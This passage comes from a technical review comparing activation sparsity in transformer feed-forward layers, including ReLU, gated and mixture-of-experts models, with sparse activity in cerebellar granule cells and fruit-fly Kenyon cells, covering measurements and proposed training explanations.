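Counting zeros also misses some of the sparsity in ReLU models, because many nonzero units matter little. In Luo and colleagues' model with 0.8 billion parameters, the active fraction was 61% lower by their measure than by a count of nonzero outputs. An active fraction of 7% by their measure would therefore correspond to about 18% nonzero outputs, well above the 2.7% in T5-Base.

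Luo and colleagues found that the limits hardly depend on model size among models with similar proportions and an expansion ratio of 2.5. Li and colleagues changed the width of the expansion layer or the number of layers separately, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this. When Luo and colleagues altered the proportions of their smallest ReLU model, they too found that deep, narrow versions were sparser.

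### Functional sparsity in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured already released models without training them further. Their method, top-p selection, ranks a layer's activations by absolute value, keeps the largest until these add up to at least a share p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. In the eight-unit example, a p of 0.8 keeps units 1 and 2 under either function.

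They tried a range of values for p, applying the same value in every layer, and recorded the average accuracy on nine tasks, such as school science questions and trivia. The critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives their results for hidden activations and the number of units that remain active in each layer of the pretrained model, which is calculated from the other columns.

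| Model | Hidden units per layer | Critical sparsity, pretrained | Units still active | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 3,400 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 59% | 4,200 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69% | 4,700 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 5,600 | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44% | 4,600 | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 50% | 4,100 | 58% |
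| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 6,900 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 47% | 2,600 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8,960 | 50% | 4,400 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71% | 3,200 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18,944 | 61% | 7,400 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13,824 | 72% | 3,900 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% | 9,500 | 69% |

In the Gemma models, as in the T5 models that Li and colleagues studied, the active fraction falls and the number of active units rises as the layers get wider. The pattern is less regular in Qwen, and Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is because its width and depth do not grow in step. The expansion ratios in these models range from 2.7 to 6, so the conventional ratio for gated layers is only a rough guide to current practice.

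The hidden activations tolerated more zeros than the layer's input vector. In the largest Gemma model, the critical sparsity was 74% for the hidden activations and 51% for the input. Critical sparsity also varied considerably from task to task, so the averages in the table depend on which tasks were tested. Szatkowski and colleagues regard these averages as lower bounds, since a method that adapts to each layer might find more sparsity.

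Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule on SwiGLU models in *Prox*. For each token, they kept the 30% of hidden activations with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. Perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. In a layer of Qwen3-8B, the activations clustered sharply around zero and roughly followed a Laplace distribution. In an exact Laplace distribution, the largest 30% of values would hold 66% of the total magnitude and 88% of the total squared magnitude, which helps to explain why zeroing the rest raises perplexity so little.

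The three functional studies use different criteria but roughly agree that, in gated models with smooth activation functions, between a quarter and a little over half of the hidden units matter for a typical token. This is a much larger share than in ReLU models, even by a measure that ignores negligible outputs.

### A mild penalty removes most activity

Training can make the active fraction much lower. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a gated ReLU model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 hidden units per layer. An average of 911 units (16%) were active. They describe this as "more than 20% sparsity", but by their counts 84% of the activations were zero. They then added an L1 penalty, which raises the training loss in proportion to the average absolute value of the hidden activations.

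With a small penalty, the average number of active units fell from 911 to 29, or 0.5% of the layer. Accuracy on seven tasks fell negligibly, from 46.4% to 46.2%. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose from 2.255 to 2.297, so perplexity increased by about 4%, which would exceed the 1% that Luo and colleagues allow. A penalty five times as large left fewer than one unit active on average and noticeably reduced performance.

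The penalty also left more than 30% of units dead, but this does not explain the low count. In another run, Cetin and colleagues almost eliminated dead units by partly re-randomising their gate weights after every training step. The average remained at 29 active units, and accuracy was 46.6%. The penalty had a stronger effect in models with more layers. At the same width, the number of active units fell from 39 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion.

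The same architecture with SiLU had all 5,632 units active and an accuracy of 47.1%. The active fraction can therefore range from 100% to 0.5% while accuracy differs by less than one percentage point. This makes it risky to infer from one model's active fraction how many active units a feed-forward layer needs. Any resemblance to the active fraction in a brain may depend on choices that developers made for other reasons, such as speed.

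### Variation between tokens and layers

The number of active units varies widely between tokens. Cetin and colleagues recorded the activity of the penalised model for about a million tokens. The tokens with the fewest active units included fragments of web addresses, such as "nih" and "gov", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "couldn", after which the next token is easy to predict. Tokens with the most included "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde". The first tokens of a text also activated many more units than later ones, presumably because the model had little context.

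Within a layer, the highest number of active units for any token was often more than ten times the average. Even with the strongest penalty, a few tokens activated several hundred units. Luo and colleagues compared the active fractions of 71,549 different tokens across models of several sizes and found that most tokens had similar fractions in all of them, so the variation is not random.

Findings differ more on which layers are sparsest. In Li and colleagues' models, the first few and last few layers were denser than the middle ones. Cetin and colleagues found the least activity in the first layers, with or without the penalty. In the penalised model, activity peaked in the first half of the network. In Wild and Anderson's model, the last two layers were the sparsest.

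### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models replace each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A small network inside the layer, called a router, picks a few experts for each token and skips the rest. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, so about 94% of the hidden units in a layer are off regardless of the experts' activation function.

The chosen experts are themselves sparse. Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity inside this model's experts and found it at least comparable to that of ordinary models, with some experts much sparser than average. If half of the units in the chosen experts mattered, about 3% of the layer's hidden units would be functionally active for a given token, close to the figure for T5-Base.

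Mixture-of-experts routing differs from the sparsity that arises within a layer because units switch on in fixed groups and designers decide in advance how many groups to use. This rigidity may make the model's predictions worse. Luo and colleagues compared small models with the same number of parameters and the same training data, and the mixture-of-experts versions predicted text worse than an ordinary transformer with a similar active fraction.

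### Published active fractions

The table gives the main results as active fractions. "Nonzero" means a unit counts as active if its output is not exactly zero. The other entries in that column are functional measures.

| Model | Activation function | Measure | Active fraction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, before training | ReLU | Nonzero | about 50% | Li and colleagues |
| T5-Base, trained | ReLU | Nonzero | 2.7% (1.1–12.0% by layer) | Li and colleagues |
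| ViT-B/16 | ReLU | Nonzero | 6.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Six-layer language model | ReLU | Nonzero | 2.6–7.1% by layer | Wild and Anderson |
| OPT 6.7B | ReLU | Nonzero | 3% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| Falcon 7B | GELU | Nonzero | 99% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| Llama 7B | SiLU, gated | Nonzero | 100% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| Llama 7B, after the switch | ReLU, gated | Nonzero | 38% | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
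| 1.5B model | ReLU, gated | Nonzero | 5.2%, with many dead units | Lomeli and colleagues |
| 1.5B model | SiLU, gated | Nonzero | almost 100% | Lomeli and colleagues |
| 1.5B model | ReLU, gated | Nonzero | 16% | Cetin and colleagues |
| 1.5B model, mild L1 penalty | ReLU, gated | Nonzero | 0.5% | Cetin and colleagues |
| 0.1B–1.2B models, limit with unlimited data | ReLU, gated | Perplexity up 1% | 6–8% | Luo and colleagues |
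| 0.1B–1.2B models, limit with unlimited data | SiLU, gated | Perplexity up 1% | 38–41% | Luo and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 1B–27B | GELU, gated | 99% of accuracy kept | 50–26% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 1B–8B | SiLU, gated | 99% of accuracy kept | 56–48% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B–32B | SiLU, gated | 99% of accuracy kept | 28–53% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
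| Most SwiGLU models tested | SiLU, gated | Perplexity up less than 3% | 30% | Liu and colleagues |

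## Why training leaves most hidden units inactive

T5-Base became sparse even though its training did not reward sparsity. One possible reason is that text and images are highly structured, so a network may need only a few units to describe each input. Li and colleagues tested this explanation and two related ones. For each, they trained the image classifier ViT-B/16 on data that lacked the supposed cause.

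### Random labels, random images and endless data

| Training data | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, with 50%, 70% or all labels replaced at random | Meaningful labels sort the data into compact categories | Every layer under 10% active |
| Images of random pixels | Natural images have a simple underlying structure | Every layer under 10% active |
| An endless supply of new random images with random labels | The network has more than enough capacity to fit its training data | Middle layers at about 10–20% |

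Sparsity can emerge without meaningful labels or natural images. Replacing up to 70% of the labels with random ones lowered the fraction of active units, and replacing all of them made the early layers sparser and the later ones denser. Training on random pixels instead of natural images also made the first four layers sparser and the last few denser.

Those two experiments do not rule out the third explanation, because large networks can memorise even random data if they see it repeatedly. In the last experiment the network never saw the same example twice, so it could not memorise the data. The rise in the middle layers suggests that the ability to fit the data accounts for some of their sparsity. But even 20% is far below the 50% at the start of training, so most of the fall must have another cause.

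How training data affect sparsity depends on a network's architecture and size. When Li and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on endless random data, almost no units remained active, whereas the same kind of data had made ViT's middle layers denser. When they trained these networks on a fixed set of random examples, the active fraction was highest in networks just wide enough to fit the data and lower in both narrower and wider ones. They did not run these controls on a language model.

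### The first gradient steps

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the training process itself, and they support this with a calculation for the start of training. Let pᵢ be the weighted sum of hidden unit i, aᵢ its activation after ReLU and vᵢ its value vector. The network's output is f = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, the target is y, and the loss is half the squared error, ½‖f − y‖². For an active unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weighted sum is

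∂loss/∂pᵢ = (f − y)·vᵢ = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vⱼ·vᵢ) − y·vᵢ

Before training, the value vectors are random, with an average of zero, and those of different units are uncorrelated. The middle term is therefore zero on average. The last term is too, because the value vectors do not yet depend on the target. This leaves

E[∂loss/∂pᵢ] = aᵢ × E‖vᵢ‖²

where E is the average over possible starting values. The result is positive for every active unit, and gradient descent moves against the gradient, so on average it lowers the unit's weighted sum. A unit with an activation of 2 and an expected squared length of 0.5, for example, has an expected gradient of 1. The reason is intuitive: an untrained unit adds a random vector to the output, which on average increases the error, and lowering its activation reduces this noise. Li and colleagues proved that the gradient is also positive for cross-entropy,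 the usual loss for language models.

The gradient shrinks as the activation does, so training on a single input would bring the sum close to zero without taking it below. But a unit uses the same weights for every input, so weakening its strong responses to some inputs can push the sum below zero for inputs that drew only weak responses. ReLU then outputs zero for those inputs.

The same reasoning helps explain which activation functions lead to sparsity. Li and colleagues found that the weighted sums shifted towards negative values in BERT models with ReLU, GELU or sigmoid, whose outputs are wholly or mostly positive. Tanh outputs are positive and negative in equal measure, so the expected gradient would push both towards zero. The BERT model with tanh did not become sparse and was also less accurate.

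The proof covers only the start of training because the first update makes the value vectors depend on the targets. If vᵢ comes to point towards y, the term −y·vᵢ becomes negative, and if it outweighs the other terms, descent raises the unit's activation. The proof also applies only to a ReLU layer directly before the output layer. In T5-Base, the active fraction fell for some time after the start and then levelled off, which is consistent with the calculation but does not follow from it.

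Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, extend the result to ReLU layers at any depth by treating all later layers as one random matrix. A layer's inputs are never negative if they have already passed through ReLU, so a positive gradient lowers the weights on average. They observed this downward drift in a five-layer network trained on random inputs and targets, but not in the first layer, whose inputs could have either sign. Their strict proof also covers only the start of training. For later steps, they argue informally that weights move most while the loss is large, and that once the predictions are good, the gradients are too small to undo the drift.

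Shvetsov and colleagues found that 89% of weighted sums ended up negative in their 124-million-parameter GPT model with ReLU, but only 44% did in an image network with batch normalisation, which recentres each unit's sums across a batch of examples. They conclude that recentring disrupts the drift toward negative sums. However, Li and colleagues found that removing batch normalisation from a similar network barely changed its sparsity in most layers, although they also had to lower the learning rate tenfold and modify the network to get it to train.

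### Large steps and noisy updates

Sparsity might also develop later, through the randomness of training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at each step. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for squared error, this is equivalent to using all the examples with random noise added to their labels. The variance of this noise is proportional to the loss, so when small steps reduce the loss, the noise fades. Large steps can make the weights jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, which keeps the loss well above its minimum and the noise strong.

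The noise affects each weight in proportion to how strongly the predictions depend on it. Noise proportional to a quantity tends to shrink that quantity. For example, if repeated coin tosses multiply a number by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, its average stays the same, but one head and one tail together leave 75% of it, so the number usually shrinks. A prediction depends on a ReLU unit's input weights only when the unit is active. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore conjecture that the noise reduces the number of training examples that activate each unit, except where the network needs the unit to fit the data.

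Earlier work proved such an effect for diagonal linear networks, a simple model in which each input has its own pair of weights and there is no activation function. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained DenseNets, a type of convolutional image network, without an explicit penalty on the weights. Typically 10% to 20% of features near the output were active in networks trained with large steps, compared with 50% to 60% in those trained with small steps. The networks trained with large steps also classified new images better, but the researchers leave open whether sparsity was the reason.

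Their measure counts highly correlated units as one, so part of the drop may reflect duplicated units rather than inactive ones. The link to transformers is also indirect, because Li and colleagues could not train T5 or ViT effectively with plain SGD and instead used optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. In their networks with one hidden layer, however, they found that larger learning rates led to sparser activations with both SGD and the adaptive optimiser Adam.

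### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Research suggests that the noise in SGD drives weights out of sharp minima and towards flat ones. In *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) assume this tendency and derive sparsity from it. They criticise earlier explanations for applying only to shallow networks, the first steps of training or special training methods.

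One explanation starts from the fact that changing an early layer's weights changes the vectors that later layers receive. At a flat minimum, such changes barely affect the loss, so the later layers must be robust to small disturbances in their input. A disturbance can pass through a hidden unit only if the unit's activation function has a nonzero slope at that point. A layer can therefore become more robust by having more units with zero slope, which are the inactive units when the activation function is ReLU.

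A layer could also become robust in other ways, such as by having small weights or by keeping the loss insensitive to its active units. Peng and colleagues rule these out partly by proof and partly by measurement, including evidence that weights tend to grow during training. For transformers, the theory also assumes some random disturbance during training, such as dropout, which switches off random units.

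Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replace this chain of inequalities with an exact equation. For one token x, the gradient of the loss with respect to the key of an active ReLU unit is gᵢx, where gᵢ measures how much the loss changes with the unit's activation. For an inactive unit it is zero. The squared length of this gradient is gᵢ²‖x‖², and it follows that

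number of active units = (total of gᵢ²‖x‖² over all active units) / (average of gᵢ²‖x‖² per active unit)

If the total is 12 and the average per active unit is 3, four units are active. Peng and colleagues prove that the total, averaged over the training data, equals a measure of sharpness they call "augmented flatness", which is lower at flatter minima. For networks that process several tokens at once, they calculate this measure as if each token had its own copy of the weights. A flatter minimum therefore means fewer active units, provided the average per active unit stays the same.

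When Peng and colleagues trained ViT-B/16, sharpness by their measure rose, especially early on, and the active fraction fell only because the average per active unit rose faster. The equation holds for dense and sparse networks alike, since any total divided by its average gives a count. It can explain sparsity only together with a reason why the average grows faster than the total, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for this. Their measurements thus give little support to the simple idea that networks become sparse because they settle in flatter regions.

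A more informative experiment by Peng and colleagues used activation functions with a flat section like ReLU's, but shifted up or down so that the output there was not zero. If training favours low activity, units should avoid the flat section, and if it favours zero slope, they should gather there. In most layers of a vision transformer, at least 70% of the slopes became zero, while at least 70% of the outputs were not zero. A unit on the flat section has a constant output, so small changes in its input have no effect. The result suggests that training makes most units unresponsive to small changes, and that they become silent only if the output on the flat section is zero. However, Peng and colleagues had chosen the functions and modified the layers to strengthen the effect.

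They also tried to increase sparsity by adding biases before each feed-forward layer, keeping the layer's input vectors long, and using an activation function that grows faster than ReLU. In ViT, the active fraction on training images fell from 10.4% to 4.6%, and accuracy on new images fell from 77.4% to 76.8%. In T5-Base, the active fraction on new text fell from 29.9% to 18.0%. These results fit the theory but do not show that flatness caused the added sparsity, because the changes affect several quantities at once. The unmodified T5-Base's 29.9% is about 11 times the 2.7% that Li and colleagues found, although both groups used ReLU and trained on web text from the same collection. None of these theories predicts a specific active fraction or explains why more data made Luo and colleagues' ReLU models sparser and their SiLU models denser.

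### Do different causes suggest a common function?

Granule cells and Kenyon cells are mostly silent because of their firing thresholds and inhibition from Golgi cells and APL. Feed-forward layers, by contrast, seem to become sparse as a by-product of how training changes the weights.

Li and colleagues describe the resemblance to brains as an interesting connection. The studies of training do not include an argument that the resemblance reflects a shared function, but one could be modeled on an example from biology. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, which suggests that the design is good for forming images. Evolution and gradient descent both tend to keep what improves performance. If both lead to expansion layers with few active units, sparsity is probably useful, and the difference in causes strengthens the case because it rules out a common origin.

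Some evidence suggests that sparsity is useful in transformers. Li and colleagues trained a ViT in which only the 128 most active of a layer's 3,072 hidden units could pass on their output. This restriction left accuracy on ordinary images unchanged at 74.8%, but raised it from 39.5% to 42.3% on images with added random noise. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, the restriction raised accuracy from 25.4% to 30.8%.

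Convergence is evidence of a function only if a trait persisted because it helped. Hidden units also became inactive when the labels were random and the network never saw an example twice. There was nothing useful to learn in that case, so sparsity cannot have arisen by improving predictions. Engineers chose the width of the expansion layer, so gradient descent did not arrive at that part of the design independently. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, moving the flat section of the activation function was enough to make most outputs nonzero.

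Performance also depends little on the active fraction over a wide range. Shvetsov and colleagues controlled the share of zero activations in four types of network and found that performance stayed nearly constant until about 70% were zero, then fell sharply. Their GPT model tolerated about 91% zeros. This suggests that sparsity is not essential to what these networks do, since the denser versions performed about as well.

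The reply seems the stronger account of why sparsity arises, but a by-product can still be useful, so it does not show that sparsity has no function. The robustness to noise that Li and colleagues found is not evidence for Marr's theory, because it requires a network to treat slightly different inputs alike, whereas Marr's granule cells make similar inputs more distinct.

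## How granule cells and Kenyon cells are wired and how many respond

In fruit flies, researchers have switched off the inhibition that helps keep most Kenyon cells silent and tested how well the flies could tell odours apart. Recordings from the fly are easier to interpret than those from the cerebellum, because an odour is a well-defined input with a beginning and an end.

### One odour in the mushroom body

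Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021), in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity in the Drosophila mushroom body calyx*, recorded activity at several stages of this pathway while flies smelled five-second puffs of odour. One of the odours, 3-octanol, excites some types of receptor neuron more than others, so some glomeruli respond strongly and others weakly or not at all. Projection neurons carry this pattern to the calyx, the main input region of the mushroom body, where their axons end in swellings called boutons. About 13 Kenyon cells grip each bouton with one claw each. A Kenyon cell receives six to eight inputs on average, and more than half of them must be active together for it to fire.

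This threshold alone can keep most cells silent. Suppose a cell has seven inputs and fires only when at least four are active. If an odour activates a random quarter of the projection neurons, the chance that the cell fires is about 7%. If the odour activates half of them, the chance is 50%. With only a fixed threshold, the fraction of active cells would therefore vary widely from one odour to another.

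Prisco and colleagues found that differences in input strength largely disappear at the Kenyon cells. Octanol and 4-methylcyclohexanol activated similar numbers of boutons, but octanol activated them more strongly. The average response in the Kenyon cells' claws was about the same for both odours. A third odour, δ-decalactone, activated fewer claws than octanol, but the active ones responded just as strongly.

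The likely cause is APL, the large inhibitory neuron, which responded more to octanol than to the other two odours. In a reconstruction of one fly's brain, APL had synapses in both directions with 126 of 136 projection neurons and 1,871 of 1,919 Kenyon cells in the calyx. Blocking its output confirmed that it evens out the claws' responses. Prisco and colleagues caution that they would need to test more odours to establish that APL's response generally scales with input strength.

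### Inhibition as a subtraction

A model of this circuit by Bergmann, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting adaptations in an inhibitory feedback circuit*, is close to the formula for a hidden unit. Slightly simplified, the activity of Kenyon cell j is

yⱼ = ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ − αT − θⱼ)

where xᵢ is the activity of projection neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its synapse onto the cell, and θⱼ is the cell's threshold. T is the total excitation that reaches all 2,000 Kenyon cells, and α sets the strength of APL. The first term is the match between an input and a key, as in a feed-forward layer. However, a Kenyon cell's key has only about six nonzero weights, and all of them are positive.

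Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of APL. Suppose a typical cell receives an excitation of 5 and a well-matched cell receives 10, while APL subtracts 5 from each and the threshold is 3. The well-matched cell has an activity of 10 − 5 − 3 = 2, and the typical cell is silent. If the odour becomes twice as strong, excitation and inhibition both double, so the well-matched cell's activity rises to 20 − 10 − 3 = 7 and the typical cell stays silent. Without APL, the typical cell would respond to the odour at both strengths.

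A feed-forward layer has no separate unit like APL, but it could perform the same calculation. In the model, T is a weighted sum of the projection neurons' activities, so subtracting αT is the same as adding a small negative weight from every projection neuron to every Kenyon cell. Hidden units in a transformer can also have negative weights, and some transformers add a constant that can act as a threshold. Bergmann and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it works only because APL in their model responds to the Kenyon cells' inputs and not to their firing.

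Using a single value of T for the whole population is a simplification, because APL can respond in one place and not in another. Amin, Apostolopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body*, stimulated APL at one end of the mushroom body and detected no response at the other end, about 250 to 300 micrometres away. When they activated only one class of Kenyon cells, APL's branches among those cells responded, but its branches among another class, 2 or 3 micrometres away, did not. They combined these measurements with a wiring diagram and predicted that a Kenyon cell inhibits itself through APL more strongly than it inhibits any other single Kenyon cell.

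### What happens without APL

In 2014, Andrew Lin and colleagues blocked the feedback between Kenyon cells and APL. More Kenyon cells then responded to each odour, and the responses to different odours became more alike. The flies could still learn to tell dissimilar odours apart, but not similar ones. To reproduce these results, Bergmann and colleagues set their model so that 10% of Kenyon cells are active with inhibition and 20% without it.

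The fly experiment fits Marr's theory well, because doubling the active fraction increased the overlap between responses to different odours and impaired the kind of learning that depends most on keeping them separate. Transformers with very different active fractions, by contrast, often perform about equally well. The fly experiment doesn't isolate sparsity completely, though, because without APL the Kenyon cells that would have responded anyway also respond more strongly.

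### How many Kenyon cells respond?

Bergmann and colleagues give the usual estimate, that about 5–10% of Kenyon cells respond reliably to each odour. The evidence includes electrical recordings from single cells by Glenn Turner and colleagues in 2008 and imaging of many cells at once by Kyle Honegger and colleagues in 2011. Lin and colleagues also used imaging.

The number of Kenyon cells counted as responding to an odour depends on whether the count includes every cell that responds in one trial or only those that respond reliably, in most trials. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* reports a continuum, from cells that respond every time the fly smells an odour to cells whose responses vary greatly between trials. According to the study's modelling, this variability comes from noise within the brain, not in the sense organs. A trained feed-forward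 layer has no such noise in normal use, so the same text produces the same activations each time.

The active fraction also depends on the odour. *Connectivity biases generate a learning hierarchy in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that flies form robust memories of odours that activate more than 20% of Kenyon cells but learn poorly about odours that activate fewer than 10%. Broader activity impaired learning in the APL experiment, but the two results concern different abilities. When an odour activates many Kenyon cells, dopamine can change more synapses, which may help a fly learn that the odour predicts food or danger. But similar odours that each activate many cells also share more of them, which makes it harder to learn a different response to each.

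The same study also found that one type of projection neuron, VL1, activates many Kenyon cells but does not support learning.

The active fraction is also not a fixed property of the circuit. After Bergmann and colleagues artificially activated Kenyon cells for 24 hours, the cells reduced their excitation, but APL also became less sensitive to them and so inhibited them less. Their odour responses therefore did not consistently fall, though the researchers had thought the cells might compensate by responding less.

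### Granule cells at rest and during walking

A granule cell has only about four inputs, even fewer than a Kenyon cell. Golgi cells send inhibitory axons to the claws where these inputs arrive (Lackey, Heck and Sillitoe, 2018, *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development*). Golgi cell dendrites reach up among the parallel fibres, so granule cells can excite the cells that inhibit them. Golgi cells also receive mossy fibre input directly, so they can inhibit granule cells without the granule cells firing first.

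Powell, Mathy and colleagues (2015), in *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells*, recorded from single granule cells with fine glass electrodes while mice sat or walked on a treadmill. In resting mice, granule cells received about 60 excitatory input events per second but fired only 0.12 times per second, or about once for every 500 events. Of the 27 cells in this part of the study, 62% did not fire while the mouse rested.

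When the mice walked, the inputs roughly doubled to 144 events per second, but the firing rate rose to 5.3 spikes per second, more than 40 times the resting rate. Four of the seven cells recorded during walking fired in bursts of about 12 spikes, with nearly two seconds between bursts. Firing increased more than the inputs did partly because frequent inputs release more of the transmitter glutamate than a synapse can clear, and the excess produces a slow current that adds to the fast ones. In a computer model of a granule cell, the fast currents alone caused 1.0 spike per second and the slow current alone caused 2.7, but the two together caused 9.3.

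A granule cell can therefore respond to a rapid run of inputs as well as to a particular combination of fibres, which departs from Marr's simple rule. Kawato and colleagues review other experiments that conflict with Marr's theory, in which a single mossy fibre was enough to make a granule cell fire at high rates and the cell's firing rate rose in proportion to its input. They also review experiments that fit the theory, in which granule cells received touch, sound and visual signals together and their response to a combination was not simply proportional to the input.

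### Dense activity and the time window

Electrodes record only a few granule cells at a time, but calcium imaging can record hundreds, using a dye or protein that brightens when calcium enters a cell as it fires. Several imaging studies, most of them from 2017, found that a large share of granule cells were active together, which seemed to contradict Marr and Albus.

In one of these studies, *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior* (2017), Sylvester, Lee and colleagues recorded 543 granule cells in zebrafish larvae whose eyes were following moving bars. The activity of 187 cells (34%) closely fitted a model based on the bars' movement. Many of these cells responded mainly to movement in one direction, so they were not all active at once, but the share is still far larger than the classical theory suggests.

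Kawato and colleagues reply that the active fraction depends on how long researchers count active cells. At 30 frames per second, each imaging frame lasts about 33 milliseconds. If half of the granule cells are active in one frame, each fires once, and the spikes are evenly spread, then about 1.5% (50% / 33) fire in any one millisecond. Kawato and colleagues choose a millisecond because Purkinje cells time their firing about that precisely in some eye movements.

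As they note, 1.5% is a minimum. The bursts Powell and colleagues recorded had a rate of about 106 spikes per second, or three or four per frame. At that rate the share would be about 5%. If many cells fired at the same time, the share would also be much higher in some milliseconds than in others.

The calcium signal can blur activity over a much longer time than one frame. In the zebrafish, the signal from a brief burst faded with a time constant of about 1.7 seconds, so 37% remained after that time. The bursts in walking mice lasted only about 0.12 seconds, and a bursting cell was firing for roughly 6% of the time. If its calcium signal faded as slowly as in the zebrafish, about a third of the signal from one burst would remain when the next began, and an observer could easily count the cell as active throughout. This calculation combines two species, and other calcium indicators may fade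 faster, but it suggests that slow signals could account for much of the apparent density of activity. Researchers can partly correct for the delay, as Sylvester and colleagues did in their model.

A millisecond may be too short a window for testing Marr's theory, however. Marr was concerned that learning about one input would interfere with what a Purkinje cell had already learned about another. Kawato and colleagues themselves estimate that a parallel-fibre synapse can be weakened within a window of around 100 milliseconds. If half of the granule cells are active within 33 milliseconds, at least half are active within 100, and a climbing fibre could then alter a large share of a Purkinje cell's synapses at once. Counting active cells per millisecond therefore supports sparse signalling from moment to moment but does not remove the problem of interference in learning.

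Kawato and colleagues also argue that most of the contrary evidence comes from evolutionarily older parts of the cerebellum in animals that were anaesthetised or had parts of the brain disconnected. That objection does not fully apply to the imaging work, because the zebrafish, for example, were awake.

### A token has no duration

Measuring the fraction of a transformer's hidden units that are active per token doesn't require choosing a time window, because the model calculates each unit's activation once per token. However, pooling several tokens has much the same effect as lengthening the window in a neural recording. If every hidden unit had an independent 3% chance of being active for each token, about 60% of the units would be active at least once in 30 tokens.

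The table lists active fractions together with the window over which each applies. The two mouse figures are calculated from average firing rates.

| Units | Condition | Window | Share active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells, fly | Smelling an odour | One odour presentation | 5–10%, reliably | Bergmann and colleagues |
| Granule cells, mouse | Resting | 1 millisecond | about 0.01% | Powell and colleagues |
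| Granule cells, mouse | Walking | 1 millisecond | about 0.5% | Powell and colleagues |
| Granule cells, zebrafish | Following moving bars | Whole cycle of movements | 34% | Sylvester and colleagues |
| Hidden units, T5-Base | Reading text | One token | 2.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Hidden units, last layer of a six-layer model | Reading text | One token | about 3% | Wild and Anderson |
| The same | Reading text | 8,192 tokens | 95.6% | Wild and Anderson |

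The fly is the closest match to a transformer, because one presentation of an odour is a discrete input, much as a token is. The share of Kenyon cells that respond to an odour is somewhat larger than the share of hidden units active for a token in T5-Base, and far smaller than the share that matter in a typical SwiGLU model. For granule cells, the share could be above or below T5-Base's depending on the time window used to count activity, so calling the cerebellum and a transformer "equally sparse" means little unless the window is specified.

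### A few inputs or a full set of weights

The three circuits differ more clearly in their wiring than in their activity. A hidden unit in T5-Base has 768 input weights, each of which can be positive or negative, so it can respond to almost any direction in its input space. A single granule cell can detect only simple combinations of the few fibres it touches, all of which excite it.

The cerebellum and the transformer also differ in where their adjustable connections are. Kawato and colleagues estimate that the human cerebellum has about 10 trillion synapses from parallel fibres to Purkinje cells and about 200 billion from mossy fibres to granule cells, so 98% of these synapses are on the output side of the expansion layer. An ungated feed-forward layer has equal numbers of input weights (keys) and output weights (values), and a gated layer has two-thirds of its weights on the input side.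 Even if every synapse onto a granule cell could change, most of the cerebellum's capacity to learn would still be in its output synapses, which correspond to the transformer's values.

In the classical picture, each cell's inputs are also a random sample of those available. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* tested this by comparing a wiring diagram with randomly shuffled versions of it. The inputs to one group of visual Kenyon cells were indistinguishable from random sampling. The same comparison showed some structure in the smell inputs to other Kenyon cells, though much less than in the wiring from receptor neurons to projection neurons. Earlier work on smell had found that most Kenyon cells sample nearby boutons more or less at random.

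Some evidence suggests that these inputs also stay fixed. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, a study of the locust, reports that the synapses from projection neurons onto Kenyon cells had a narrow range of strengths and showed no short-term changes. A wider range would be more likely if learning had strengthened some synapses and weakened others. The study does not rule out slower changes.

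### Biased wiring

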